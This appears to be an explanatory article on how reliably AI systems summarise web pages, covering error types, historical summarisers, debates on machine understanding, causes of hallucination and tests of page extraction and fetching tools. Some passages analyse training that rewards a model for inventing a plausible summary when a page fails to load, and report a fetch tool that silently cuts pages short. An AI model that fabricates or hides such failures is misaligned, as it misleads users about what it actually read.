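# Can AI systems summarise web pages reliably, and what errors do their summaries make?

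## What a summary of a web page is and how it can be wrong

Automatic summarisation means using a computer program to shorten a text while keeping its main content. Nearly every system that now does this is a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It can write fluent prose by repeating this prediction. Chatbots built on these models will summarise a page when a user pastes in its address, and Google shows an AI-written answer with links, called an AI Overview, above some of its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure of more than 2 billion users for that feature.

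Before these products existed, people had the idea that a machine with a good enough command of language could read the web and tell them accurately what is on any page. It is hard to tell how far this has come true from the published error rates, which range from a few per cent to over half. Some of that range comes from real differences between systems, but a good deal of it arises because researchers test different tasks and count different things as errors.

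### Three tasks under one name

Sometimes a user, or a researcher running a test, gives the model the text itself. Any mistake then comes from how the model reads the text or writes the summary, since the input contains the whole source. For example, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave several models BBC news articles and had trained annotators mark every part of each one-sentence summary that the article did not support.

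Summarising is harder when a user types "summarise this article" followed by an address, because the system must first retrieve the page. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the feature that retrieves pages for its Claude models, describes such a request as a cue to fetch. If the user names a page without giving its address, the system must also search for it and may find the wrong one.

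A system may also answer a user's question from several pages. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, the system first fetches documents, and the model then writes its answer from them. AI Overviews work this way, and Xu and colleagues place them closer to retrieval-augmented generation than to a chatbot answering from what it retained in training. A claim in such an answer can match one page and conflict with another. An answer can also represent its pages accurately and still be bad because the pages were poorly chosen.

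Results from one task are therefore a poor guide to performance on the others. A model that makes few errors when given the text may not receive the text of a live page at all, and an audit of search answers counts errors in choosing pages together with errors in reading them.

### From page to summary

A system summarises a live page in roughly five steps: it fetches the page, extracts the text, selects what matters, writes the summary and attaches citations.

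Fetching can fail when the page is behind a login or a paywall, or it can return an old copy. According to Google's *URL context* documentation, the page-reading tool for its Gemini models checks a stored index first and fetches the live page only if the index has no copy. Google warns developers that the content may be out of date.

Extraction turns the page's code into plain text and can lose parts of the page. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's tool does not handle pages that JavaScript assembles in the reader's browser. A developer can also cap the length of the text, and the tool cuts off anything beyond the cap. Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper is about 125,000 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model handles as single units), and its sample code sets the cap at 100,000. With that cap, a paper of that size would lose its last fifth, which might include the section on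 limitations.

To summarise a web page, a model has to leave out nearly all of it, and it may leave out a sentence that limits a finding. Most of this selection happens inside the model, but some can happen earlier. A newer version of Anthropic's tool lets Claude write code that filters the page before the text reaches the model's input.

Then comes the writing, one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and the software picks one of the likely ones. Slightly simplified, the notation of Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, gives this probability as

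*P*(next token | tokens so far, *C*, *Q*),

where *C* is the supplied text and *Q* is the request. The source affects the result only by shifting these probabilities. Nothing in the expression compares a finished sentence with the page. The probabilities also carry everything the model absorbed in training, and that can outweigh *C*. In the illustration that Zhang and colleagues give, the supplied text concerns "Paris 2024", and ordinary word-by-word generation still favours "Tokyo".

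Citations come last, and a link can point to a page that does not contain the claim beside it. Anthropic's tool can record the exact characters each citation refers to, which makes these errors easy to check for. For fetched pages, the developer has to turn citations on.

### Faithful to the source, or true

A summary's source is the page or text it summarises. A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, even if the source is wrong. It is factually accurate if its claims are true, whether or not they appear in the source.

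*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between a true summary and a faithful one with a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful because it contradicts the passage, while one that repeats the passage's claim is faithful even though the claim is false.

One of the BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used reported on the race for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. One model's summary and the summary written by a BBC journalist both correctly gave the year as 2016. By the standard of faithfulness, both had added an unsupported claim, meaning one the source does not back. (The model's summary also changed the name of a candidate, Zac Goldsmith, to "Zac Goldwin", which is an error by any standard.) An unsupported claim that is false, or that nobody can trace to anything, is a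 fabricated claim. A claim that conflicts with the source is a contradicted claim.

How many unsupported claims turn out to be true depends on the models and on which claims are counted. In the 2020 study, more than 90% of the material that models added from outside the article was wrong. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) counted only entities, such as names, and found that more than half of the unsupported ones were correct. Both results are too old to describe current models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tested newer models and checked their claims against outside knowledge, so that true claims missing from the source would not count as errors. It still found errors, especially in claims that required reasoning or synthesis beyond the source.

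Researchers have disagreed about whether a summary may add true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues argued that it may if the addition is accurate and improves the summary, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game. This is reasonable for a reader who wants to learn about the subject, but not for one who wants to know what is on the page. Someone checking a page of bad medical advice needs to see the bad advice, and a summary that silently corrects it makes the page look better than it is. Faithfulness to the page therefore matters most for the old hope of having machines read the web. Factual accuracy matters more for AI Overviews, because most people using them have asked a question and do not care which page answers it.

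The error rate can change a lot depending on what counts as an error. In 2024, Bao and colleagues had people label summaries of short passages, choosing summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. When they counted only clear and unwelcome errors, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained a hallucination, the usual term for content the source does not support. Including debatable cases and harmless true additions raised the figure for the same summaries to 84%.

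### Ten errors from one short page

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) explain their types of error by taking a three-sentence text about an Ebola vaccine and writing one faulty sentence for each type. The same method works for a web page. The page below is fictional, including the clinic and the people on it.

> **Evening walks and sleep: results of our 12-week study**
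>
> *Posted 4 May 2026*
>
> The Pellworth Sleep Clinic followed 120 adults aged 50 to 70 with mild insomnia for 12 weeks. Those who took a half-hour walk after dinner gained more sleep than those who did not. Participants chose for themselves whether to walk, so the study cannot show that walking caused the difference. The 64 walkers gained an average of 24 minutes a night, and the 56 others gained 5. Among the walkers, women fell asleep faster and men woke less often. Helen Brandt, who led the study, said the result "may justify a randomised trial". Tom Wickes, a sleep physician who had no part in it, called walking "the best treatment we have for poor sleep".
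>
> *Correction, 2 September 2026: the walkers gained 24 minutes a night. We first gave the figure as 31.*

Evaluators usually test a summary for faithfulness by splitting it into atomic claims, each a single factual statement, and checking whether the source supports each one. Either a person or a second model, called an automatic judge, can do this. The last column of the table shows the likely result for each faulty sentence.

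| Error | Faulty sentence in the summary | Would a check for unsupported claims catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claim | The health ministry paid for the study. | Yes |
| Contradicted claim | The clinic assigned people to the two groups at random. | Yes |
| Swapped number | The 56 walkers gained more sleep than the 64 others. | Yes |
| Two claims merged | Women and men who walked fell asleep faster and woke less often. | Yes, once someone splits the sentence up |
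| Wrong attribution | Brandt called walking the best treatment for poor sleep. | Yes, if the speaker stays part of the claim |
| Opinion given as fact | Walking is the best treatment for poor sleep. | Only on a strict reading |
| Overgeneralisation | People who walk in the evening sleep longer. | Only on a strict reading |
| Outdated information | The walkers gained 31 minutes of sleep a night. | Only against the corrected page |
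| Omitted qualification | Adults who walked after dinner gained more sleep than adults who did not. | No |
| Omission of the main point | The clinic followed 120 adults with mild insomnia for 12 weeks. | No |

The fabricated claim is easy to catch because the page doesn't mention a ministry. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested automatic checkers of that period and found them comparatively good at spotting added information, though GPT-3.5-Turbo still caught only about half of it. The researchers suspected that unfamiliar names and events made such errors easier to spot. Merged claims lack this clue, since every word of the faulty sentence comes from the page. To find the error, a checker has to split the sentence into four claims: that the women fell asleep faster (supported), that the men did (unsupported), that the women woke less often (unsupported) and that the men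 did (supported). *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional financial texts designed to invite this error, with a bank that expands one kind of business in London and opens another in Frankfurt.

Whether several of these errors count as errors depends on how strictly the checker reads. The words "best treatment" are on the page, so a lenient checker will pass the sentence that presents Wickes's opinion as fact, while a strict one will object that the page supports only the claim that Wickes holds this view. Researchers disagree about this too. Tang and colleagues count such sentences as factual errors. In their example, a summary states as fact one speaker's opinion that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, found speakers' statements retold as fact in 21% of 192 conversation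 summaries by the model Llama 3.3 70B, but left this error out of their hallucination count, reasoning that it does little harm when the stakes are low.

Overgeneralisation, which means stating a conclusion more broadly than the source does, raises a similar difficulty. "People who walk in the evening sleep longer" is so close to the page's second sentence that the error can go unnoticed, but it turns a past result about 120 people into a present-tense claim about everyone.

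The figure of 31 minutes is a different kind of problem, because it was on the page until September. If the system fetched a copy stored in the summer and the checker uses the same copy, the checker will judge the summary faithful.

An omitted qualification is a hedge, condition, date, sample or attribution that limited a claim in the source but is missing from the summary. The example in the table nearly copies the page's second sentence, so every atomic claim in it passes. It is misleading because it leaves out the third sentence, about people choosing their own group. Sometimes the omission changes the claim itself, and a careful checker could flag it. For example, "Brandt said the result justifies a randomised trial" drops a "may". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on clinical text, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that when they distorted uncertainty,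 they almost always turned a hedged statement into a definite one. The errors therefore do not cancel out over many summaries.

A checker can look for lost qualifications if its instructions name them. Pawar and colleagues tell their automatic judge to flag dropped hedges and broadened claims along with invented details. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives its judge six questions on certainty, including whether the summary has left out words like "may" or "suggests". Two tests can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same summaries because only one checks for lost qualifications.

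In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this loss. Caveats, comparisons and other facts that put a headline result in proportion made up 25% of the facts in their sections from 300 quarterly company filings, but only 9% of those in the summaries. Models that read a summary by GPT-5.4-mini instead of the full text reached a different investment view (bearish, neutral or bullish) in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7.0% when they reread the full text. A summary can cause such changes even when it is factually correct, though the figures do not transfer directly to people because the readers were models.

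An omission, where the summary leaves out something important in the source, is even harder to detect. The last sentence in the table is entirely faithful to the source but useless, because it doesn't mention what the clinic found. None of the ten error types that Pawar and colleagues list for their judge covers omissions. To find one, somebody has to decide beforehand what a good summary of the page must contain, and Ramnath and colleagues explain that this is difficult because what is necessary depends on the reader. So they used two deliberately harsh rules. Under the first, a summary failed if it skipped any speaker's turn in the conversation that was more than a greeting, and 30% failed. Under the second, a summary failed if it left out any detail, and 73% failed. Neither figure is a rate of bad summaries, since a summary is supposed to leave out details.

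The boundaries between the types of error are also unclear. Pagnoni and colleagues had three people judge each sentence and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.58 on whether a sentence was faithful and 0.39 on which kind of error it contained, even among sentences that all three had marked as wrong. Other groups, including the broadcasters who have audited AI assistants on the news, use different lists of error types, so counts by type can seldom be compared directly across studies.

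Studies also count errors in different units. A hallucination rate can be the share of summaries, claims or sentences that a test marks as unsupported or contradicted. Because one bad sentence makes the whole summary count as wrong, the same errors can produce a higher rate per summary than per sentence. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the main topics of broadcast interviews for Tang and colleagues, 8.8% of its sentences and 22.2% of its summaries contained an error.

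None of these rates measures how much harm the errors do. If a summary swapped the sizes of the two groups at the Pellworth clinic, any competent check would find the error, but it would mislead hardly anyone. A summary that left out that the participants chose their own group would pass the check, even though readers would lose the page's only warning against concluding that the walks worked.

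## Does a reliable summary require understanding?

The hope that machines would one day read the web rests on the argument that a system could summarise web pages if, and only if, it understood them. To summarise a page, a system has to pick out what matters without changing what the author asserts, and on this view both tasks require understanding what the page means.

The argument supports only part of this conclusion. If both tasks require a grasp of meaning, understanding is necessary for a good summary but may not be sufficient. A press officer can fully understand a study and still write a release that leaves out its limitations. The claim that understanding is necessary is also questionable, because a program that only counted words produced some of the earliest computer-made abstracts.

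### Abstracts from word counts

Hans Peter Luhn of IBM described that program in *The Automatic Creation of Literature Abstracts* (1958). An IBM 704 computer scanned the full text of an article, scored each word by its frequency and distribution, ranked the sentences by those scores, and printed the top ones as an "Auto-Abstract".

Luhn set aside the commonest words, such as "the", along with the rarest, and treated the words in between as significant. Within each sentence he looked for stretches where significant words stood close together, and scored a stretch as

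score = (number of significant words)² ÷ (number of all words in the stretch).

A stretch of seven words, four of them significant, scores 4² ÷ 7, or about 2.3. Each sentence gets the score of its highest-scoring stretch.

A program like this can hardly fabricate a claim, since it copies every sentence from the source. The worst it can do to a single sentence is remove the context, so that a reader of "he denied it" can't tell who denied what. It is weaker at choosing which sentences to include. On the fictional page from the Pellworth Sleep Clinic, "walk" and "sleep" would probably count as significant, and the program might well print the sentence reporting that the walkers gained more sleep. Whether it also printed the warning that participants chose their own group would depend on how many frequent words the warning contained. So a system with no understanding can reproduce each claim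 faithfully, but nobody could rely on it to keep the sentence that limits a finding.

### A program for reading the news

DeJong (1979), in *Skimming Stories in Real Time*, held that a computer had to understand a text before it could summarise it. He wrote that early work on machine translation had taught researchers that translation required understanding and that understanding was very hard for a computer. He defined understanding a text as creating "an unambiguous, conceptual representation" of it, independent of the text's wording and including events and causes that the text only implies. DeJong was a doctoral student of Roger Schank at Yale, whose group held that people follow a story by drawing on scripts, their knowledge of how familiar kinds of event usually go.

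His program, FRUMP (Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program), took stories directly from the United Press International news wire. It held about fifty simplified scripts for events such as earthquakes, kidnappings and strikes. The script for an arrest, for example, predicted that police would go to the suspect, there might be a fight, and the suspect would be taken to a police station and charged. FRUMP used clues in the story to choose a script, searched the text for the details that the script predicted, and skipped the rest. A separate program turned the filled-in script into a summary in English, French, Spanish, Russian or Chinese.

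When this worked, it was better than copying the opening of the story. FRUMP's summary of a story about an earthquake in Greece in June 1978 included the magnitude, 6.3 on the Richter scale, and the number of people injured, three, both of which were missing from the agency's first sentence.

FRUMP got a news story from March 1979 badly wrong. Arab states had pledged money to help Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, fight off an invasion from Tanzania, and Amin had vowed that his troops would not invade "one inch" of Tanzanian soil. FRUMP's summary began, "Idi Amin has sent troops into Tanzania." The program had chosen its script for fighting, in which one side sends troops to the other, and had put the two sides in the wrong roles. DeJong traced the failure to one word missing from the program's dictionary, "pledged".

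After DeJong added the word, FRUMP chose the script for foreign aid and reported that Arab nations "have given" Amin the money. DeJong presented this version as a success, although in the story the nations had only promised the money. The corrected summary omitted that qualification, even though the word DeJong had added expressed it.

On 5 April 1979 DeJong ran FRUMP on the wire for 24 hours. Of the 368 items that came in, 121 were news stories of a kind that a script could describe. FRUMP had the right script for 29 of them and processed 11 correctly. It ignored another 13. The most common cause of failure was its vocabulary of only about 1,100 words, and DeJong saw no obstacle to adding thousands more except the effort. Yet he had criticised earlier researchers for claiming that their systems needed only more words and more knowledge of the world. FRUMP could handle far more real text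 than those systems, but people still had to supply its knowledge by hand, one type of event at a time. Its scripts also did not work for articles that argue a case, which are common on the web.

FRUMP misread stories or produced nothing when it lacked the relevant knowledge, which is consistent with the claim that a reliable summary requires understanding. These failures provide little evidence about whether understanding is enough to make a summary reliable, because FRUMP never had the knowledge needed to test that.

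### From the news wire to the web

Google's index held over a billion documents by 2000, according to its co-founder Sergey Brin. In an interview that Fortune (2025) dates to October of that year, his co-founder Larry Page said that the ultimate search engine "would understand everything on the Web". The fuller version in Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page* also includes the remark "We're nowhere near doing that now." Page had said in an early interview, reprinted in Search Engine Land's *On Google's 21st birthday, a look back in time*, that doing the best job in search required artificial intelligence.

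Larry Page reasoned that almost everything is on the web, so a machine that understood it all could answer practically any question. This follows only if an accurate reading of the web yields true answers, but many pages are wrong and many contradict each other.

Google itself had succeeded without needing to understand web pages. Older search engines ranked pages by how often the search term appeared in them, whereas Larry Page ranked them by the links from other pages, and users found the results far better. Like Luhn's program, his method used a count in place of a judgement about what mattered.

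*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) proposed a way for programs to use web pages without having to interpret their text. Page owners would add hidden labels stating the content in a form that programs could process. Each statement would be a triple of subject, verb and object, such as "this person – works at – this clinic", and each part would have its own unique identifier. Shared reference documents, called ontologies, would define how the terms relate, so that a program could work out that a university in Ithaca is in New York State.

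The identifiers were meant to remove ambiguity. In one of the article's examples, a company hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers' birthday parties, but the clowns turn up at post offices because the company's database contains billing addresses. Separate identifiers for postal and street addresses would prevent the mistake.

Berners-Lee and colleagues wrote that machines would comprehend "semantic documents and data, not human speech and writings", and would not truly understand even those. The meaning would come from people, such as an office manager at a clinic who used off-the-shelf software to label its web page. This works well for opening hours but less well for the Pellworth page. A triple can record that the walkers gained 24 minutes a night. Somebody would have to write further triples to record that the participants chose their own group and that this limits what the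 study can show. Any program that collected only the first triple would omit that warning. Besides, most of what people publish on the web is still ordinary prose.

In 2006, Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington urged AI researchers to take up machine reading, the automatic understanding of text without human supervision. Five years later, Etzioni wrote in *Nature* that web search was about to change from listing pages that contain a user's keywords to answering questions directly (reported in Gianchandani, 2011, *20 Years Later, "Search Needs a Shake-Up"*). Direct answers save users the reading, but they also mean that fewer users will see the page and notice a mistake.

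### The octopus on the cable

Large language models then produced fluent prose without scripts, labels or any explicit representation of meaning. They had learned from text alone. Whether text alone can teach meaning had been the subject of a long argument on Twitter in 2018, which the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces back to a blog post. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, then set out the case that it cannot. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

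*Climbing towards NLU* bases its conclusion on a definition of meaning as the relation between linguistic form (the words themselves) and communicative intent (what a speaker wants to achieve with them). It represents meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use *e* to convey. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. On this view, a system that has only ever seen expressions cannot learn the intents, however many expressions it sees.

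Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how B replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. For a while, its small talk is convincing. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can send the kind of praise that B used to send, and A takes this for understanding. But when a bear attacks and A, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never connected the words to actual bears or sticks.

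The catapult example is more relevant than the bear example to judging summaries. A finds the octopus's reply meaningful because A knows what a good reply would mean, so the octopus gets credit for interpreting that A has done. People who read a fluent summary without opening the page are in a similar position to A. The definition also bears on faithfulness. Helen Brandt of the Pellworth clinic said that her result "may justify a randomised trial" to avoid promising too much. If Bender and Koller are right, a model trained only on text has learned which words tend to appear near "may", but not what people use the word for.

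One objection to the argument is that its conclusion covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Developers now also train their models on images, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether the code they write passes tests. A defender of the argument can reply that ratings are a poor substitute for direct experience of things like bears and sticks. But the strict claim, that a system trained only to predict text could not learn meaning even in principle, no longer applies to the models in use.

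Another objection is that people write about the world, so their text contains regularities that come from it. Someone predicting the next move in thousands of written chess games would do far better by working out where the pieces stood, even if they had never seen a board. Similarly, a model may have to keep track of who did what to whom in order to predict text well. This still wouldn't count as understanding under Bender and Koller's definition, but it may be enough for writing a summary.

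Present-day chatbots readily suggest how to use the sticks against the bear, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The octopus could learn only from two people's messages, whereas the web contains plenty of advice on bears. A sceptic can therefore attribute any success to similar text in the training data, which makes the general claim hard to test.

"Climbing towards NLU" imagines an octopus that learns language only from intercepted messages, and argues that it could not tell someone how to fend off a bear because it has never connected words to things. Summarising requires less, because a faithful summary has to follow from the page, and both are text. If the octopus had learned that "the clinic assigned people at random" conflicts with "participants chose for themselves", it could avoid writing the second when summarising a page that contains the first, without knowing what a clinic is.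 Choosing what to include is harder to do without understanding. To know that a warning about self-selection matters more than the number of weeks a study lasted, a system needs some idea of what readers will do with the summary.

### What each view predicts

These positions lead to different expectations about where summaries go wrong. If understanding is necessary and sufficient, errors should be most common on pages that are hard to follow, with tangled sentences or unstated causes, and should become rarer as models understand more. A model that could answer every question about a page would also summarise it correctly. A capable model should therefore summarise short, clear pages like Pellworth's without difficulty.

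On Bender and Koller's view, the quality of a summary should depend more on how familiar the page is than on how difficult it is. Models should do well on pages that resemble many others and make mistakes on plainly written pages that say something unusual. These mistakes should read as smoothly as the rest of the summary. They should be most common where the author's intent matters most, as with irony, hedges and opinions quoted from others. More training text would shift the mistakes towards rarer pages but not eliminate them.

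Models may also understand a page well enough and err for other reasons, such as how developers train them and what users ask for. In that case, a model could correctly answer the question "Did the participants choose their own group?" and still leave the fact out of its summary. Its errors would also tend in one direction. A model that misunderstood hedges would sometimes turn a firm statement into a doubtful one, but when the models tested on clinical text changed how certain a statement was, they almost always made a hedged statement definite. This pattern is hard to explain by poor comprehension alone, though a model without understanding could still produce it if firm statements are more common than hedged ones in the text it learns from.

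### Why a fluent model still errs

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in the data a model learns from, in its training, or as it writes. They note that causes from different stages can compound one another. Their survey draws on 30 works and leaves out another 58 whose full text they could not get. It covers every kind of hallucination, including those in answers a model gives from memory. It is therefore a better guide to which causes exist than to how much each contributes to faulty summaries.

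The best-established cause is what training measures. In the main stage of training, the model's penalty on a text of *T* tokens is

*L* = −Σ log *P*(token *t* | all earlier tokens), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*.

Suppose the model gives the word "may" in Brandt's sentence a probability of 0.5. The penalty is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Any other word with that probability would get the same penalty, even one that could be replaced by a synonym without changing the meaning. The formula measures how surprising a word was, not how much the claim depends on it, so it gives no extra weight to words that limit a claim. Models can still learn to reproduce details from a source accurately, since copying a figure from earlier in a text is often the best way to predict it.

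A longer summary also gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if it is very likely to get each detail right. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of 20 details right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one summary in five would contain a mistake. These numbers are illustrative, and real errors are probably not independent.

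Examples can also teach a model to add information. The BBC journalist's summary of the London mayoral race includes an unsupported year, and a model trained to imitate that summary receives a lower penalty when it includes the year too.

That year also gives good evidence that a model's stored knowledge leaks into its summaries: unless the model that wrote "2016" made a lucky guess, it was drawing on its training. One can express the influence of a source on any word as a ratio,

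*P*(word | *C*, *Q*) ÷ *P*(word | *Q*),

where *C* is the page and *Q* the request. A ratio near 1 means that the page made almost no difference to the word. If many websites had repeated the Pellworth clinic's first figure of 31 minutes before the correction, a model trained on them might write 31 with the corrected page in front of it. Lamba and colleagues describe a related effect outside summarising: models that received requests in Arabic offered ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where something local would have fitted better.

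It is less certain how many wrong claims come from leakage. The model might have produced "Zac Goldwin" by imperfectly recalling a name from elsewhere or by assembling "Goldsmith" incorrectly from its pieces, and we cannot tell which from the summary alone.

Training can also reward guessing. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* points from a guess and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

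*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, which means *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the model should guess only when it is more likely right than wrong. With a three-point penalty, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but applying it to summaries takes some conjecture. It applies most clearly when a page fails to load. A model can report that the page didn't load, or it can infer a plausible summary from the words in the address. If graders prefer a complete-looking answer and don't check it against the page, training will favour the invented summary. FRUMP had no such incentive, and it ignored stories that contained nothing it could use to fill a script.

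Guessing explains fabricated claims better than it explains lost qualifications, which are more likely due to compression. A summary has to drop words, and qualifying words are the easiest to drop. The sentence "evening walks may improve sleep" is ungrammatical without "improve", but it reads better without "may". Phrases such as "in adults aged 50 to 70" or "according to the manufacturer" are just as easy to remove.

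A traditional way of scoring summaries could do little to discourage this. It counts how many words of a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's version. If the reference is "evening walks may improve sleep", then "evening walks improve sleep" matches four of its five words. So does "evening naps may improve sleep", which is about something else. A missing "may" counts the same as any other missing word, and in a hundred-word summary it would barely change the score.

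Short qualifiers are grammatically easy to delete, but it is only a conjecture that models drop them first and do so because of compression. Models may instead have learned a confident style from headlines and press releases, or from raters who prefer firm answers. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by allowing longer summaries. The hedges should return if compression is the cause, whereas a model that has learned to sound confident will use the extra space for more firm statements.

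## Tests of how systems read the page itself

Most researchers who test summarisation give the model clean text. But a live page is code, with its text scattered among menus, advertisements, tables, images and scripts, and a system has to convert it into a form the model can read. Training and compression can distort the page only after this step.

### Four forms of the same page

Usually, a program extracts the page's main text by discarding whatever it classifies as menus, advertisements and footers, then passes the rest to the model. This removes the layout, the images and often the tables. Extractors also sometimes return text from hidden parts of a page, and the grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026) cover this case.

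A system can instead give the model the page's HTML code. This keeps the rows and columns of a table, but the tags take up much of the input. *Dripper* (2025) describes a simplified HTML that takes a model less computation to process. Unless the system runs the page's scripts first, both versions lack any text those scripts would add.

Browsers also build an accessibility tree, an outline that screen readers use to present a page to blind people. It lists each element's name and role, such as heading, link or button. It includes text that scripts have added, since the browser has already run them. It leaves out most of the visual layout, and it represents a photograph only by whatever description the site's owner wrote.

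A screenshot shows what a visitor would see, including charts and tables. It lacks link addresses and any text in the page's unopened tabs, and the model has to read the words from pixels.

### How much text survives extraction

Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested 13 extraction programs on a collection of 2,008 pages of seven kinds, gathered between September 2025 and March 2026. The score compares the words that a program returns with a reference copy of the page's main text. If *P* is the share of returned words that belong to the main text, and *R* is the share of the main text that the program returned, then

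F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

and a perfect extraction scores 1.

The best score was 0.93 on articles, 0.79 on forums and 0.67 on product pages. Many programs discard anything labelled as a comment, which on a forum is the main content. Shops often keep product descriptions in a block of data that these programs don't read. Two extractors built on small language models had the same weakness.

Foley's own program scored highest overall. Foley had tuned it on most of these pages, but it also led on 511 pages held out for a fair test. *AICC* (2025) reports scores of 0.82 for MinerU-HTML, one of the language-model extractors, and 0.64 for Trafilatura, a widely used rule-based program, on a test set built by MinerU-HTML's own makers. Foley found a much smaller gap between the two, 0.83 to 0.79. So it is hard to say which extractor is best, but on both test sets the extractors do worse on forums than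 on pages in general.

A program can score highly and still leave out the most important sentence. The main paragraph of the fictional Pellworth page has 115 words by Foley's counting method, and 17 of them are the warning that participants chose their own group. A program that returned the whole paragraph except the warning would have a *P* of 1, an *R* of 98 ÷ 115 and a score of 0.92.

### Text, code or screenshot

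In *PIXELRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how well a model answered questions from extracted text and from screenshots of the same pages. They turned about seven million Wikipedia articles into 30 million screenshots. For each question, a search program picked the three best matches, either screenshots or chunks of text, and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, answered from those. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model got 71.6% right from text and 78.8% from screenshots.

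Most of the gain came from finding the right part of a page, which improved when the researchers trained the search program on screenshots. With the untrained search program, the model scored 73.8% from the screenshots and 72.2% from text that software extracted from them. A summary of one named page would probably show a gain closer to this 1.6-point difference, at least if the page is mostly prose. Raw HTML did worst, at 59.8%, because the tags made the input 3.8 times as long.

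Converting pages to text damaged tables most. In the article on the 2010 Champions League final, the extractor reduced the table of match statistics to empty separators, so the number of shots on target was missing from the text. In another case, the extractor dropped the year headings from a list of honours, and the model assigned an entry to the wrong year. Anyone checking that answer against the page would mark it as contradicted and probably blame the model, although the extractor had removed the information the model needed.

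Screenshots help only models that read images well. Qwen2-VL-2B, an older and smaller model, answered 44% of the questions correctly from screenshots and 56% from text. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered 77% correctly from screenshots and 71% from text. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026) tests this skill by having 15 models rebuild 1,115 pages as HTML from pictures alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first, with the fewest errors in the text and the best tables.

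Wang and colleagues removed menus and sidebars before taking their screenshots, and Wikipedia carries no advertisements, so the results may not hold for a cluttered commercial page.

### When the page does not arrive

A web server answers each request with a status code, and 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often that code is misleading. In October 2026 a simple program that does not run scripts requested 7,293 pages and received a 200 for 60.2% of them. In about a fifth of those cases the main content was missing, and the program had instead received an empty frame that scripts were meant to fill, a bot check, an error page or a cookie notice. Servers refused the program's requests for another 21.5% of all the pages.

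Overall, the main content arrived for just under half of the pages. This rate does not represent the whole web, because about two thirds of the addresses came from an older collection of cited sources, and many of those addresses no longer work. The rate was still only about half for pages on the 10,000 most popular sites. A program that runs scripts, as a browser does, recovered many of the missing pages but took about 12 times as long per page.

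A model may not detect that a page is an empty frame. Zhang gave Qwen3-32B the text of each response and asked what kind of page it was. The model identified half of the 68 unusable pages and classified most of the empty frames as real content. A few simple rules, mainly one that flagged any page with fewer than 930 characters of text, caught 79% of the unusable pages.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested the commercial tools that fetch pages for models. They built pages containing codes that no model could guess, and between September and November 2026 they asked OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 and xAI's grok-4.3 to report the codes. None of them ever returned a code that a script had to add to the page.

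Page length caused less trouble. The OpenAI and Anthropic tools delivered every code on pages of up to 2 megabytes. The xAI tool delivered only those in the first half megabyte and didn't tell the user that it had cut the rest. Half a megabyte is about three times the size of a typical popular homepage, so the limit affects few pages. Developers have a good reason to cap the length, because Anthropic's tool used about 760,000 tokens to read the 2-megabyte page.

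Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to list what automated readers may open. Only Anthropic's tool requested that file, so a site that relies on it to keep automated readers out will exclude Claude but not the other two.

Tools sometimes return an outdated version of a page. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the new version within about half an hour, while those from Anthropic and xAI could stay out of date for a day or more. If someone had asked about the Pellworth page on the morning of its correction, another user asking that evening might still have got the figure of 31 minutes. Anthropic's tool also kept reporting a repaired page as broken for as long as the researchers checked, up to about 11 hours.

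### What assistants do with a page they cannot open

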